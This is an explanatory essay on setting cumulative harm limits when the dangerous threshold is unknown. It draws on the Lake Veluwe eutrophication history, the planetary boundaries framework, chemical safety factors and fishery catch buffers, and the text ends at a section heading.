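# Setting cumulative harm limits when the dangerous threshold is unknown

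## Totals, thresholds and what can be unknown about them

A cumulative harm limit caps the total of many contributions rather than any one of them. Such limits are meant for diffuse harms, where each contribution is too small to matter or to notice alone. Examples include greenhouse gas emissions, catches from a shared fishery and fertiliser washing off farmland. If damage rose smoothly with the total, choosing a limit would mean trading a little more harm against a little more benefit. The choice is harder when the system changes abruptly at some total and nobody knows what that total is.

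### A lake that flipped

Ecologists often illustrate abrupt change with shallow lakes. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how these lakes can be either clear and full of underwater plants or murky with algae and suspended mud, and how each condition tends to sustain itself. In a clear lake, the plants hold the sediment down and take nutrients out of the water. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud. The fish also eat most of the tiny animals that would otherwise graze on the algae. Phosphorus, a nutrient in sewage and fertiliser, feeds the algae and can turn a clear lake murky.

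Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is unusually well documented. It dates from a land reclamation project in 1957, covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) used decades of monitoring data to trace its history in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication*. At first the bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and meadows of stonewort grew on it. Then sewage plants and many small streams from farming areas brought in more and more phosphorus. By the early 1970s the stonewort had gone and algal blooms lasted all year.

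No single farm or sewage plant caused this. Before the authorities stepped in, the lake was receiving more than 3 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, or more than 90 tonnes in total. A stream carrying 100 kilograms a year would have supplied about a thousandth of that, and diverting it would have made no visible difference. A rule applied to each act separately works badly here. If the test is how much harm a stream does alone, this stream passes, and so does every other stream like it. If each source is capped at 100 kilograms, the total can still grow with the number of sources. The harm a kilogram does also depends on what is already in the water. It does almost none in a lake far from the threshold and a great deal in a lake close to it. A limit on the total avoids these problems, but somebody has to measure the total and somebody has to divide the allowance among the sources.

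### Control variable, threshold, hysteresis, lag

The control variable is the measured quantity to which the limit applies. For Lake Veluwe, it could be the concentration of phosphorus in the water or the load, which is the amount of phosphorus that flows in each year. The concentration is more closely tied to the harm, but a government can cut the load more directly. Choosing which substance to limit also requires evidence. In *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, Schindler (2012) argued that cutting phosphorus is the only method with a record of success, and that no long-term whole-lake experiment or case history supports controlling nitrogen instead or as well.

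A threshold, or tipping point, is the value of the control variable at which the system shifts abruptly. Flores, Montoya and colleagues (2024) add in *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system* that a small disturbance near that value may be enough to set off the shift, and that self-reinforcing change then speeds it up. In Lake Veluwe, for example, the stonewort disappeared at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre.

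It did not come back when the concentration fell to 0.20. It returned only below 0.10. This is hysteresis, in which undoing a shift requires going well below the level that caused it. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, a modelling study, illustrates how wide the gap can be. Its simulated lake could be in either condition at any load between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, depending on whether the load had risen or fallen to that level. Lake Veluwe is not the lake in that model, but the comparison is suggestive. In 1979 the authorities cut its load to about 1 gram per square metre a year, which in the model's units is a fall from more than 8 to a little under 3. That would take a lake from above the two-state range to inside it, where a murky lake stays murky.

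Lake Veluwe stayed murky for years, even though its algae declined quickly. Chlorophyll, the green pigment ecologists use to measure algae, dropped from peaks above 200 micrograms per litre to around 50, but wind and bream, a fish that feeds in the mud, kept sediment suspended in the water. The whole lake became clear again only in 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare and the stonewort had begun to spread into deeper water.

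A lag is a delay between a change in pressure on a system and the system's response. Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, distinguish two kinds. The initial lag runs from the start of the pressure to visible damage, and the feedback lag runs from relief of the pressure to recovery. Hysteresis can lengthen a feedback lag or make it permanent, but long lags also arise without it. Phosphorus stored in soil and sediment can keep leaking into the water, so that the control variable stays high long after the inputs have stopped. Hocherman and colleagues cite an estimate that phosphorus that built up in the Yangtze basin over a few decades could take centuries to millennia to return to its baseline. In Lake Veluwe, the phosphorus concentration fell promptly after 1979 but the water did not clear, so stored phosphorus was not the main obstacle. Waiting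 is enough when there is only a simple lag, but hysteresis calls for a deeper cut in the pressure or a different intervention, such as removing the bream.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Threshold uncertainty means not knowing where the threshold lies. The figures of 0.20 and 0.10 for Lake Veluwe come from hindsight, which we don't have for the climate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cite the range of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide that Johan Rockström and colleagues gave for keeping the large polar ice sheets, and note that nobody knows where within it the ice sheets would start to collapse. Each new high that passes without incident proves that level safe, but the distance to the threshold remains unknown.

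Impact uncertainty is uncertainty about how much harm crossing the threshold would do. A town might know exactly how much phosphorus would push its lake past the threshold, yet have little idea how much harm the loss of fishing, swimming and drinking water would do. This uncertainty affects how much the town should be willing to give up to avoid crossing the threshold, but not where the threshold is.

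There may also be no threshold at all, and the lake case is disputed. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. In its simulations of lakes with two stable states, averaging over more years separated the data into two clusters. In the real lakes, averaging over more years made a single line fit better, and with five-year averages nutrients explained over 80% of the variation in chlorophyll. That is strong evidence against a sudden jump in algae as the general rule. It is weaker evidence against the account of Lake Veluwe, because chlorophyll there also followed phosphorus down without much delay, while the plants and the clarity of the water were slower to recover. However, Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone could not formally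 demonstrate cause and effect, and their figures for plant cover in the early 1960s are estimates from counts of the birds that ate the plants. Lake Veluwe illustrates a threshold with hysteresis well, but it is weak evidence that most lakes have one. Without a threshold, harm rises with the total, and nothing in the system marks a natural place to set the limit.

The remaining unknown is whether anyone would notice the threshold being crossed. In the model in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), pushing a total to an untried level may trigger a catastrophe after a random delay, so one may already be under way because of an earlier action. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) covers a related case, in which passing an unknown tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely, and surviving so far is good news about where that point lies.

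How reassuring a quiet period is depends on the delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. Suppose that after a crossing the catastrophe has the same chance of arriving every year. If it takes two years on average, the chance of ten quiet years after a crossing is less than 1 in 100, so a quiet decade is reassuring. If it takes fifty years on average, that chance is about 4 in 5, so a quiet decade is very weak evidence of safety. A long delay may leave time to retreat before the new state sets in, provided somebody realises that retreat is necessary. This is why there is interest in early-warning signals, which are measurable changes in a system's behaviour that may show a threshold is near.

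### Known odds and unknown odds

Any of these gaps may or may not come with probabilities. CORE Econ's *Prudential policies to address fundamental uncertainty about environmental tipping points*, part of an economics textbook, uses "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities or can estimate them reliably, and "fundamental uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Much of the research literature calls the latter "ambiguity".

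Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, tested both known and unknown odds in a laboratory game. Groups of six paid into a common account, and if the account fell short of a threshold, the players lost 90% of their remaining money. The threshold was a multiple of €20 between €0 and €240. In one version, every value was equally likely and the players knew it. In another, a student in a separate room, who did not know the purpose, spread 50 balls over a blank grid however they liked. A draw from the resulting distribution set the threshold, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds.

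Scholars have long disagreed about whether a rational person should treat ambiguity differently from risk. The statistician Leonard Savage held that a rational person's choices always imply a set of personal probabilities, in which case ambiguity is just risk with subjective odds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that in some situations many reasonable people choose deliberately and consistently, yet no set of probabilities fits their choices. This disagreement matters when setting a limit because a limit based on expected costs requires probabilities, whereas one set at the bottom of the threshold's possible range requires only the range.

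### Ten parties and one threshold

A small example helps to compare the rival answers. Ten parties, such as countries, firms or farms, can each carry out up to 30 units of a harmful activity, earning 1 per unit. The harm depends only on the total across all ten. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 units. If the total passes it, each party loses 50 (500 in all), no matter how large the excess is.

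There is no danger up to 100 units. Each unit beyond that raises the chance of crossing the threshold by one percentage point, until crossing is certain at 200. Three totals compare as follows when the activity is shared equally.

| Total units | Units per party | Combined gain | Chance of crossing | Expected combined loss | Expected net result, all ten | Expected net result, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
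| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 0 | +100 | +10 |
| 150 | 15 | 150 | 50% | 250 | −100 | −10 |
| 300 | 30 | 300 | 100% | 500 | −200 | −20 |

The −10 in the middle row is the average of two possible outcomes. Each party ends up with 15 if they are lucky and −35 if they are not. The bottom row shows what happens if every party does as much as it can. A limit on each party guarantees a particular row only if it accounts for the number of parties. For example, a cap of 15 units each allows a total of 150 with ten parties and 300 with twenty.

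Of these three totals, 100 gives the best result, but the ranking depends on the numbers, so it does not settle where the limit should go. If a crossing cost each party 5 instead of 50, the combined results would be 100, 125 and 250, and the order would reverse. Impact uncertainty by itself need not change the ranking. If a crossing might cost each party either 20 or 80, with equal chances, the average loss is still 50, and the table is unchanged for parties who care only about averages. Ambiguity is a bigger problem. Parties who know the range from 100 to 200 but not the odds within it cannot calculate the expected combined result for a total of 150, because the chance of a crossing could be anything from zero to certainty and the result anything from +150 to −350. The example also assumes that a threshold exists and that the loss follows a crossing at once, which may not be true in real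 cases.

There are five main positions on what to do. Proponents of planetary boundaries, which are limits on nine global environmental processes, set the ceiling at the cautious end of the uncertainty, which is 100 in the example. A second approach subtracts a precautionary buffer from the best estimate of the threshold, based on a calculation of how large the measurement error might be. Under a safe minimum standard, society maintains a chosen level of protection unless the cost is unacceptably large. Economists who balance expected costs would let the total rise until one more unit added as much expected damage as benefit. Others doubt that a ceiling based on fear of an uncertain threshold will hold, wherever it is set. Barrett and Dannenberg predict in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that collective action should fail once the uncertainty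 is wide enough, because each party then gains by leaving the restraint to the others.

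## The view that the limit belongs at the cautious end of the uncertainty: planetary boundaries

In the example with ten parties, one answer is to stop at 100 units, the highest total that is certainly safe. Rockström, Steffen and colleagues applied that reasoning to the whole Earth in *Planetary Boundaries* (2009). They proposed nine limits, including ones for climate change, species loss and freshwater use.

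### The case for stopping early

The argument starts from the Holocene, the period of roughly 10,000 years since the last ice age. The climate and the chemistry of the air stayed within a fairly narrow range, and agriculture and complex societies developed under those conditions. Rockström and colleagues take the Holocene range as the reference point for a desirable planet because people have since invested so heavily in land and infrastructure suited to it. They say those conditions might last thousands of years more without human pressure. Nobody has comparable evidence that large societies can thrive in some other state.

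They also argue that a lack of visible damage is a poor guide to safety. Pressure can wear down a system's resilience, its capacity to absorb disturbance, for a long time before an abrupt change occurs. A society that waits for visible damage before choosing a limit may therefore choose too late.

Another attraction of the rule is that it requires little knowledge. One more unit beyond 100 would gain the ten parties 1 and might lose them 500, and they can decide against it without knowing how likely the loss is.

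The drawback is that the limit ignores the stakes. The rule would still give 100 if crossing the threshold made each party lose only 5, even though the parties would then do better with no limit. Economists have reworked planetary boundaries in terms of expected costs partly for this reason. Rockström and colleagues, however, were writing about changes on the scale of continents or the planet that could be catastrophic and irreversible, and the case for ignoring the exact stakes is much better when they are known to be enormous.

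### From ice sheets to 350 parts per million

The scientists first pick a process that helps regulate the state of the planet. They then choose a control variable for it, looking for the most comprehensive measurable quantity. Next, they estimate a zone of uncertainty within which the threshold may lie. Finally, they set the boundary at the lower end of the zone, or at the upper end for quantities such as ozone, where less is worse.

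In the planetary boundaries framework, a threshold is a feature of the natural system that exists whatever people want. People choose the value of a boundary, setting it at what they judge to be a safe distance from the threshold.

For climate change, the main control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and the zone of uncertainty is based on geological data. Carbon dioxide has declined over the last 65 million years while the planet has cooled. The data suggest that Earth was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues reasoned that if large ice sheets appeared somewhere between 550 and 350 as the concentration fell, then raising it above 350 may eventually destroy some of them, and the risk grows towards 550. They set the boundary at 350, the lower end of the zone, when the concentration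 was already about 387.

They gave two supporting reasons. First, climate models of the day, which included only fast feedbacks such as changes in clouds and sea ice, implied about 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Adding slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C, so the models might badly understate long-term warming. Second, the climate was already changing visibly at 387 parts per million, with Arctic summer sea ice retreating and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets losing mass.

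Hysteresis makes it questionable to infer the concentration at which ice will melt from the concentration at which it formed. As with the stonewort in Lake Veluwe, loss and return can happen at different levels. An established ice sheet can survive in a climate too warm for a new one to form, which would put the real danger at a higher concentration than the geological record suggests and make 350 more cautious than it first appears. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how large this effect is.

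In the ten-party example, a total of 100 carries no risk because the threshold cannot be lower. A limit of 350 does carry some risk, because "give or take 100" is an error margin and the threshold could lie below it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and 100 is one standard deviation, there is about a 16% chance that the threshold lies below 350. If 100 is two standard deviations, the chance is about 2%. The safety of a limit at the lower end of the zone therefore depends on how the zone was drawn.

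The upper end of the zone has since fallen. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, an account of the 2025 assessment in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, puts the start of the high-risk range at 450 parts per million. The boundary stayed at 350 because the rule for setting it depends only on the lower end of the zone. The present concentration is 426, according to Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an interactive companion to the latest assessment. That is about three-quarters of the way through the current zone, but it would have been less than two-fifths of the way through the original one.

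Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which measures the extra energy that human activity traps near the surface. It covers other greenhouse gases and airborne particles as well as carbon dioxide. The 2009 boundary was 1 watt per square metre, with a zone up to 1.5, and Globaïa puts current forcing at 3.1. So the planet is still inside the zone for carbon dioxide but at about twice the upper end of the zone for radiative forcing. Rockström and colleagues treated the two measures as roughly equivalent in 2009, since the cooling from particles was offsetting the warming from the other gases, but warned that this balance could change.

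### Limits without a known threshold

The procedure is easiest to apply to climate change, because there is at least some evidence about the carbon dioxide level at which large ice sheets form. For most of the other processes, Rockström and colleagues knew of no global threshold. The table gives their 2009 values. Nitrogen and phosphorus share one boundary. Aragonite is a form of calcium carbonate that corals and many shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells.

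| Process | Boundary in 2009 | Zone of uncertainty | Global threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide | 350–550 ppm | Several, in parts of the climate system |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation at 80% of its pre-industrial level | 80–70% | Likely |
| Ozone depletion | 5% loss | 5–10% | None clear outside the polar regions |
| Phosphorus | Flow into the ocean at 10 times the natural rate | 10–100 times | Probable, but timing very uncertain |
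| Nitrogen | 35 million tonnes taken from the air a year | 35 to about 49 million tonnes | Unknown |
| Fresh water | 4,000 cubic kilometres consumed a year | 4,000–6,000 | Regional ones exist |
| Land use | 15% of ice-free land under crops | 15–20% | Unlikely; regional ones likely |
| Loss of species | 10 extinctions per million species a year | 10–100 | Likely at local and regional scales |
| Airborne particles | None set | None set | Unknown |
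| Chemical pollution | None set | None set | Unknown |

They had two reasons for setting limits anyway. Clearing land or overloading rivers with nutrients can push many separate lakes, forests and coasts over local thresholds, and enough local collapses add up to a global problem. These slow changes can also make the planet less able to withstand other pressures. Forests absorb carbon, for example, so clearing them brings the climate closer to its own thresholds.

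This explains why land use belongs on the list, but not why the boundary should be 15% rather than 12% or 20%. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that some of their figures are rough. They call the nitrogen value "a first guess only" and describe it in two ways, as about a quarter of what human activity currently takes from the air and as about a quarter of what land ecosystems take naturally. For extinctions, they used the fossil record, which shows that species normally die out at a rate of 0.1 to 1 per million a year. The boundary of 10 is ten times the top of that range.

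Phosphorus is the oddest case. Too much of it flowing into the sea can starve the deep ocean of oxygen, and such episodes may explain some past mass extinctions. One model suggested that a sustained rise of little more than 20% above the natural inflow could have been enough to start them. Applied strictly, the rule of setting the limit at the lower end of the uncertainty would therefore give a very tight limit. Rockström and colleagues instead allowed ten times the natural inflow, reasoning that the process plays out over about 10,000 years. In their own modelling, a tenfold inflow lasting 1,000 years raised the oxygen-starved share of the ocean from 14% to 22%, far short of a complete collapse. Human activity had already raised the inflow to eight or nine times the natural rate, so their limit was just above the existing level. Their choice depends on a judgement about how far ahead to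 look, which the rule does not specify.

Critics, including José Montoya and colleagues in 2017, have often taken the boundaries for a list of tipping points. Rockström, Katherine Richardson and Will Steffen, who helped develop the framework, replied to Montoya and colleagues in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework*. They wrote that a boundary is not a threshold, and that they assume most of the nine processes have no global threshold. Where there is good evidence of one, they place the boundary short of it. They regard the outcome of the separate dispute over whether individual ecosystems have thresholds as immaterial to the framework.

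The reply is right about what the 2009 paper claimed, but it weakens the case for any particular number. If a threshold exists, the lower end of the zone is the lowest total at which the disaster might happen. Without one, the zone is only the range where scientists think the risk becomes worrying, and the argument that one more unit could trigger the disaster no longer applies.

Montoya and colleagues also worried that limits encourage harm, since people may feel free to ignore nature's details as long as they stay below the limit. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen answered that extinctions are running at 10 to 100 times the boundary rate, so getting back below it would require transforming how people manage land and sea, and staying there would require keeping the new practices. They added that the same objection would apply to the conservation targets their critics preferred. Their reply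 seems fair while the world is far over the limit. But if a process has no threshold, harm still occurs below the limit, and a world that settled at the limit of 10 extinctions per million species a year would be losing species at ten times the top natural rate.

### What a limit does once the world has passed it

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues judged that humanity had crossed three boundaries, for climate, nitrogen and species loss. The 2015 update added land use. In 2023 Richardson, Steffen and colleagues counted six in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, and the framework had values for all nine for the first time. The 2025 assessment added a seventh, ocean acidification, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, which recounts this history.

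The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) now publishes an assessment of the planetary boundaries every year. The latest, PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), published in September 2026, again found seven of the nine boundaries breached. According to idw's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a notice on a German science news service, all seven breaches are the largest so far, and only ozone and the global load of airborne particles have improved over the past decade. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that climate, the living world, nutrient flows and synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk.

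The rise from three breaches to seven partly reflects changes in the framework. Chemical pollution could not count as a breach in 2009 because it had no boundary then. Ocean acidification is a less clear case. Globaïa gives the current aragonite saturation as 2.85, compared with the 2.9 that Rockström and colleagues reported in 2009. Their boundary was 2.75, or 80% of a pre-industrial value of 3.44, so 2.85 is a breach only under a stricter boundary. The trends are still real, but the number of breaches is a poor measure of how fast conditions are getting worse.

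Reapplying the rule after the limit has been passed can also weaken it. Suppose the ten parties have drifted up to a total of 140 and nothing has happened. If crossing the threshold does its damage at once, they now know that the threshold lies above 140. The cautious end of the remaining range is 140, so reapplying the rule would raise the limit to 140 and excuse the overshoot. Parties who expect this have little reason to respect the original limit. The next unit also carries more risk, with a 1 in 60 chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 1 in 100 for the first unit above 100.

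The climate boundary has not drifted upwards in this way, and the delay in the Earth's response is a good reason to keep it where it is. Ice sheets take centuries or longer to respond fully. Rockström and colleagues list as an uncertainty how long a control variable can stay too high before the system crosses its threshold. A few decades above 350 parts per million are therefore weak evidence that 350 was too strict.

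A boundary that the world has already crossed can still serve as a target for recovery. Ozone depletion is the only case where the world has crossed a boundary and then returned within it. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen write that the world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s and came back by phasing out the responsible chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. The latest reading is 286 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead. The boundary, a 5% loss from the pre-industrial level of 290, is about 276. This is good evidence that governments can bring a global total back under control, but not that publishing a planetary boundary helps them do it, because the treaty came some two decades before the framework. Since the framework was published in 2009, pressure on the breached boundaries has mostly increased.

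The framework also offers little guidance on how to get back within the boundaries after crossing them. Its authors say that they provide no roadmap, so the framework doesn't settle how fast to cut or who should do it. Another difficulty is that Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that humanity was inside all the others. That was already false in 2009, and humanity is now outside seven of the nine. If a damaged biosphere absorbs less carbon, for instance, the safe limit for the climate may be lower than the published one.

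### Novel entities and a limit of zero

The rule needs an uncertainty range with a lower end, and synthetic chemicals don't obviously have one. The framework groups them with plastics and other new materials as "novel entities". More than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures are registered for production and use, and nobody knows what most of them do at planetary scale, alone or together. Chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, were in commercial use for about 40 years before anyone realised they were a threat.

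Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues had no threshold to estimate in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2022), so they compared how fast companies were making and releasing new substances with how fast societies could test and monitor them. They concluded that humanity was outside the boundary because production and release were outpacing testing and monitoring. Chemical production has grown 50-fold since 1950, according to *Safe planetary boundary for pollutants, including plastics, exceeded, researchers say* (2022), a news release about the work.

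Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities”*, replied that this is a "societal boundary" and not a planetary one, because it measures how well chemical screening keeps up. He thought that humanity had probably crossed the planetary boundary too, but that nobody had shown where it was. He proposed a moratorium on new chemicals until regulators had cleared the backlog of untested ones. His criticism has some force, because if governments doubled their laboratory capacity, the world would move towards safety on this measure even if pollution didn't fall. Still, comparing the two speeds is useful when nobody can estimate the total a system can bear, because people can at least observe, and so limit, how quickly they add to what they don't understand.

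In 2023 Richardson and colleagues set the limit for novel entities at zero, reasoning that the only truly safe condition is one in which these substances are absent. In practice the limit applies to substances that nobody has fully assessed, and the framework tracks it through the share of chemicals in use that are untested, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Novel entities* explains. This applies the rule about the cautious end literally, since if the threshold could be anywhere, the lowest possible value is zero.

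By July 2026 some of the framework's contributors opposed a limit of zero. In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) call for a "reboot". Six of them had worked on the 2022 paper, and others help to lead the annual Health Check. They accept that zero follows from a strict idea of precaution. But they argue that it will always be broken, because societies depend on these substances and will go on making them, and nobody can test them all. They add that a limit of zero gives no way to distinguish a small breach from a disastrous one or to decide which chemicals regulators should deal with first, and that it is inconsistent with the other eight boundaries, which tolerate some risk.

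They separate two meanings of "safe". Pure precaution means safe from the unknown, which leads to zero. Operational precaution accepts a workable amount of uncertainty while trying to keep the combined stress below levels that could erode the planet's resilience. In place of a single control variable, they propose three kinds:

- Pressure covers extraction, production and waste, with indicators such as the volume of chemicals made each year. It allows the earliest action but is furthest from the harm.
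- State covers where substances accumulate, for example in polar regions and deep-sea sediment.
- Impact covers effects on living things. One indicator would expose cells in a laboratory to water or soil samples and measure the toxicity of the whole mixture, including chemicals that nobody has identified. It is closest to the harm and leaves the least time to prevent it.

Jahnke and colleagues do not set a limit for any of the three, so for now they offer a better list of things to measure in place of an unworkable number. Others doubt that a single number is possible. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (2022) calls quantifying one boundary for all novel entities "an insurmountable task" and considers only one family, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" (PFAS). In *Towards safe and just planetary boundaries for novel entities* (2026), Diamond, Shalin and colleagues,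 including Rockström, want a framework under which societies keep the benefits of novel entities while reducing the pressure on ecosystems and health, rather than one that aims for their absence.

### Whose idea of safe

Jahnke and colleagues faced the same ignorance as Richardson and colleagues but moved away from zero because they took a different view of how much ignorance is tolerable, not because chemicals had been found to be less harmful than people had feared. This difference illustrates a general objection to planetary boundaries, which is that each number also contains a decision about how much risk to accept, even though it looks like a finding of natural science, and scientists have no special authority to make that decision for everybody else.

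On the bell-curve reading of the ice-sheet figures, in which 100 parts per million is two standard deviations, someone who would accept a 1 in 6 chance that the threshold lies below the limit would choose 400. Someone who insisted on 1 in 1,000 would choose a little under 300. The evidence and the threshold are the same in both cases. So a government that adopts 350 on the grounds that the science requires it has also adopted an attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing.

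Rockström and colleagues acknowledged this in their 2009 paper. They wrote that choosing a safe distance "involves normative judgments", described the ocean acidification value as subjective, and included ethical grounds among their reasons for limiting extinctions. They argue that their method keeps the judgement in one place and leaves out political feasibility. They contrast it with the target of holding warming to 2°C, which was based on projected damage, views about what damage is acceptable and a sense of what was politically realistic. Leaving out feasibility is an advantage, because once negotiators have adjusted a limit to what they think they can achieve, nobody can tell from the number how dangerous the situation is.

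The defence would be stronger if public descriptions of the framework were as clear about the role of judgement as the original paper is. PIK's website calls the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails". This matters outside academic journals because, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, legally binding action plans in the European Union now build on the boundaries. Judgement also enters the framework at more than one point. The phosphorus limit changed a great deal with the decision to look a thousand years ahead rather than ten thousand, as did the limit for chemicals with the choice between two meanings of "safe".

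Publishing the zone alongside the boundary partly meets the objection. A reader who sees both 350 and 450 can disagree about where to stop without disputing the climate science. To do so, the reader needs to know what the ends of the zone mean, and in particular how likely the threshold is to lie outside them.

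## The view that the buffer should be computed from the size of the error

Stopping at the cautious end of the uncertainty requires knowing the lowest possible threshold, and often nobody does. An alternative is to decide how much risk of crossing the threshold is acceptable and calculate the limit from that. In the ten-party example, where each unit above 100 adds one percentage point of risk, parties who accept a 5% risk would stop at 105, and those who accept a 50% risk would stop at 150, their best estimate of the threshold.

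The precautionary buffer is therefore 45 units at a tolerance of 5% and zero at 50%. The buffer also depends on how much the parties know. If research narrowed the range to between 140 and 160, a 5% tolerance would give a limit of 141 and a buffer of only 9.

Regulators of chemicals, fisheries and marine mammals have formulas of this kind, and climate scientists express carbon budgets in a similar way. Some of the formulas are based on much more calculation than others.

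### Dividing by 100

Toxicologists usually start from an animal experiment. They find the highest dose at which the animals show no observed harm and divide it by 100:

safe daily dose = highest dose without observed harm ÷ (10 × 10)

One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 35 milligrams for an adult weighing 70 kilograms.

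The factor of 100 was chosen before it was explained as two factors of ten. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it in 1954, and *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the choice as arbitrary. An international committee on food additives adopted it a few years later as a single margin for several problems, including differences between species, illness and additives that reinforce one another. Regulators settled on the two tens only in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the justification then no longer included mixtures. In the 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each ten into a part for how the body takes up and removes a chemical and a part for how strongly the tissues respond. He chose the parts to fit the existing total so that nobody would have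 to re-evaluate every chemical.

Martin and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether the factor of 100 is large enough. One data set compares the dose of 61 cancer drugs that killed a tenth of the animals with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The mouse dose was more than ten times the human dose for 37% of the drugs, and the rat dose for 19%. Cancer drugs are a poor guide to chemicals in food, because doctors usually inject them and the patients are already very ill. Data on 60 other compounds imply that the part of the factor meant to cover differences in how people take up and remove a chemical would be too small for about 9,000 people in a million. The usual aim is for a safe dose to affect no more than 1 to 10 people in a million. Other parts of the factor may be large enough to protect these 9,000 people from harm, but the shortfall is good evidence that 100 is not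 the worst-case margin that people often take it for.

Small effects are easy to miss in small experiments, so an experiment with fewer animals tends to give a higher dose without observed harm. Dividing that dose by 100 then gives a looser limit. A margin computed from error should instead give a stricter limit when the data are less certain. In the benchmark dose method, which does this, toxicologists fit a curve to the results, estimate the dose that causes a chosen small effect, and use the lower end of the confidence interval as the starting dose.

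In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, their advice for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) recommend the benchmark method. They keep 100 as the default factor for chemicals that lack better data, but they want an international expert group to examine its basis. Regulators worldwide use the number, so EFSA can't easily change it alone.

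When the rule is applied to one chemical at a time, it has the same flaw as a cap on each stream into Lake Veluwe, because someone can stay below every individual limit and still consume a harmful mixture. European regulators have therefore begun to apply the factor of 100 to totals, as in *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, an EFSA assessment of pesticides that might cause malformations of the head and face. Suppose someone eats ten pesticides with the same effect, each at one five-hundredth of the dose that is harmless in animals. Each pesticide passes on its own, but together they add up to one-fiftieth of the harmless dose, a margin of 50 instead of the required 100. The EFSA assessors kept the factor of 100 because they had no evidence for a different one, which is weaker support than evidence for 100 itself.

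### Catch limits and the tolerated chance of overfishing

US fisheries managers use a formula in which the size of the error appears explicitly. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, which is the largest catch that keeps fishing within the highest rate the stock can sustain. Because this is a best estimate, a catch of exactly that size has about a 50% chance of being too large. Managers then choose a lower chance, and their choice determines a smaller allowable catch. Federal guidelines forbid them to go above 50%. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the formula is:

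allowable catch = overfishing limit × exp(z × σ)

Here σ (sigma) is the spread of the error, and z is the position on the bell curve that corresponds to the tolerated chance. The value of z is 0 for a 50% chance, about −0.25 for 40% and about −1.64 for 5%.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US west coast, adopted a σ of 0.36 for its best-studied stocks after scientists measured how much successive assessments of the same stock had differed. Based on judgement rather than measurement, it doubled that figure for stocks with poorer data and doubled it again for those with the poorest. For an overfishing limit of 1,000 tonnes, the allowable catch in tonnes is as follows.

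| Data on the stock | σ | 45% chance of overfishing | 40% chance | 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.36 | 956 | 913 | 553 |
| Moderate | 0.72 | 913 | 833 | 306 |
| Poor | 1.44 | 834 | 694 | 94 |

The council has mostly used tolerances of 40% to 45%, so its buffer for a well-studied stock has been under a tenth. Successive assessments tend to share data and assumptions, so their disagreement probably understates the true error. The council later raised σ for these stocks to 0.5. At a 40% tolerance, this lowers the catch from 913 tonnes to 881.

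A 40% chance of crossing would be reckless if one crossing caused a collapse. Overfishing in a single year is usually a small, reversible mistake that managers can correct after the next assessment. The ten parties can't correct a crossing. At a total of 140, they would gain 140 and face a 40% chance of losing 500, for an expected loss of 60. A tolerance that makes sense in one field may not make sense in another, because the percentage doesn't reflect what happens after a crossing.

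### Potential biological removal

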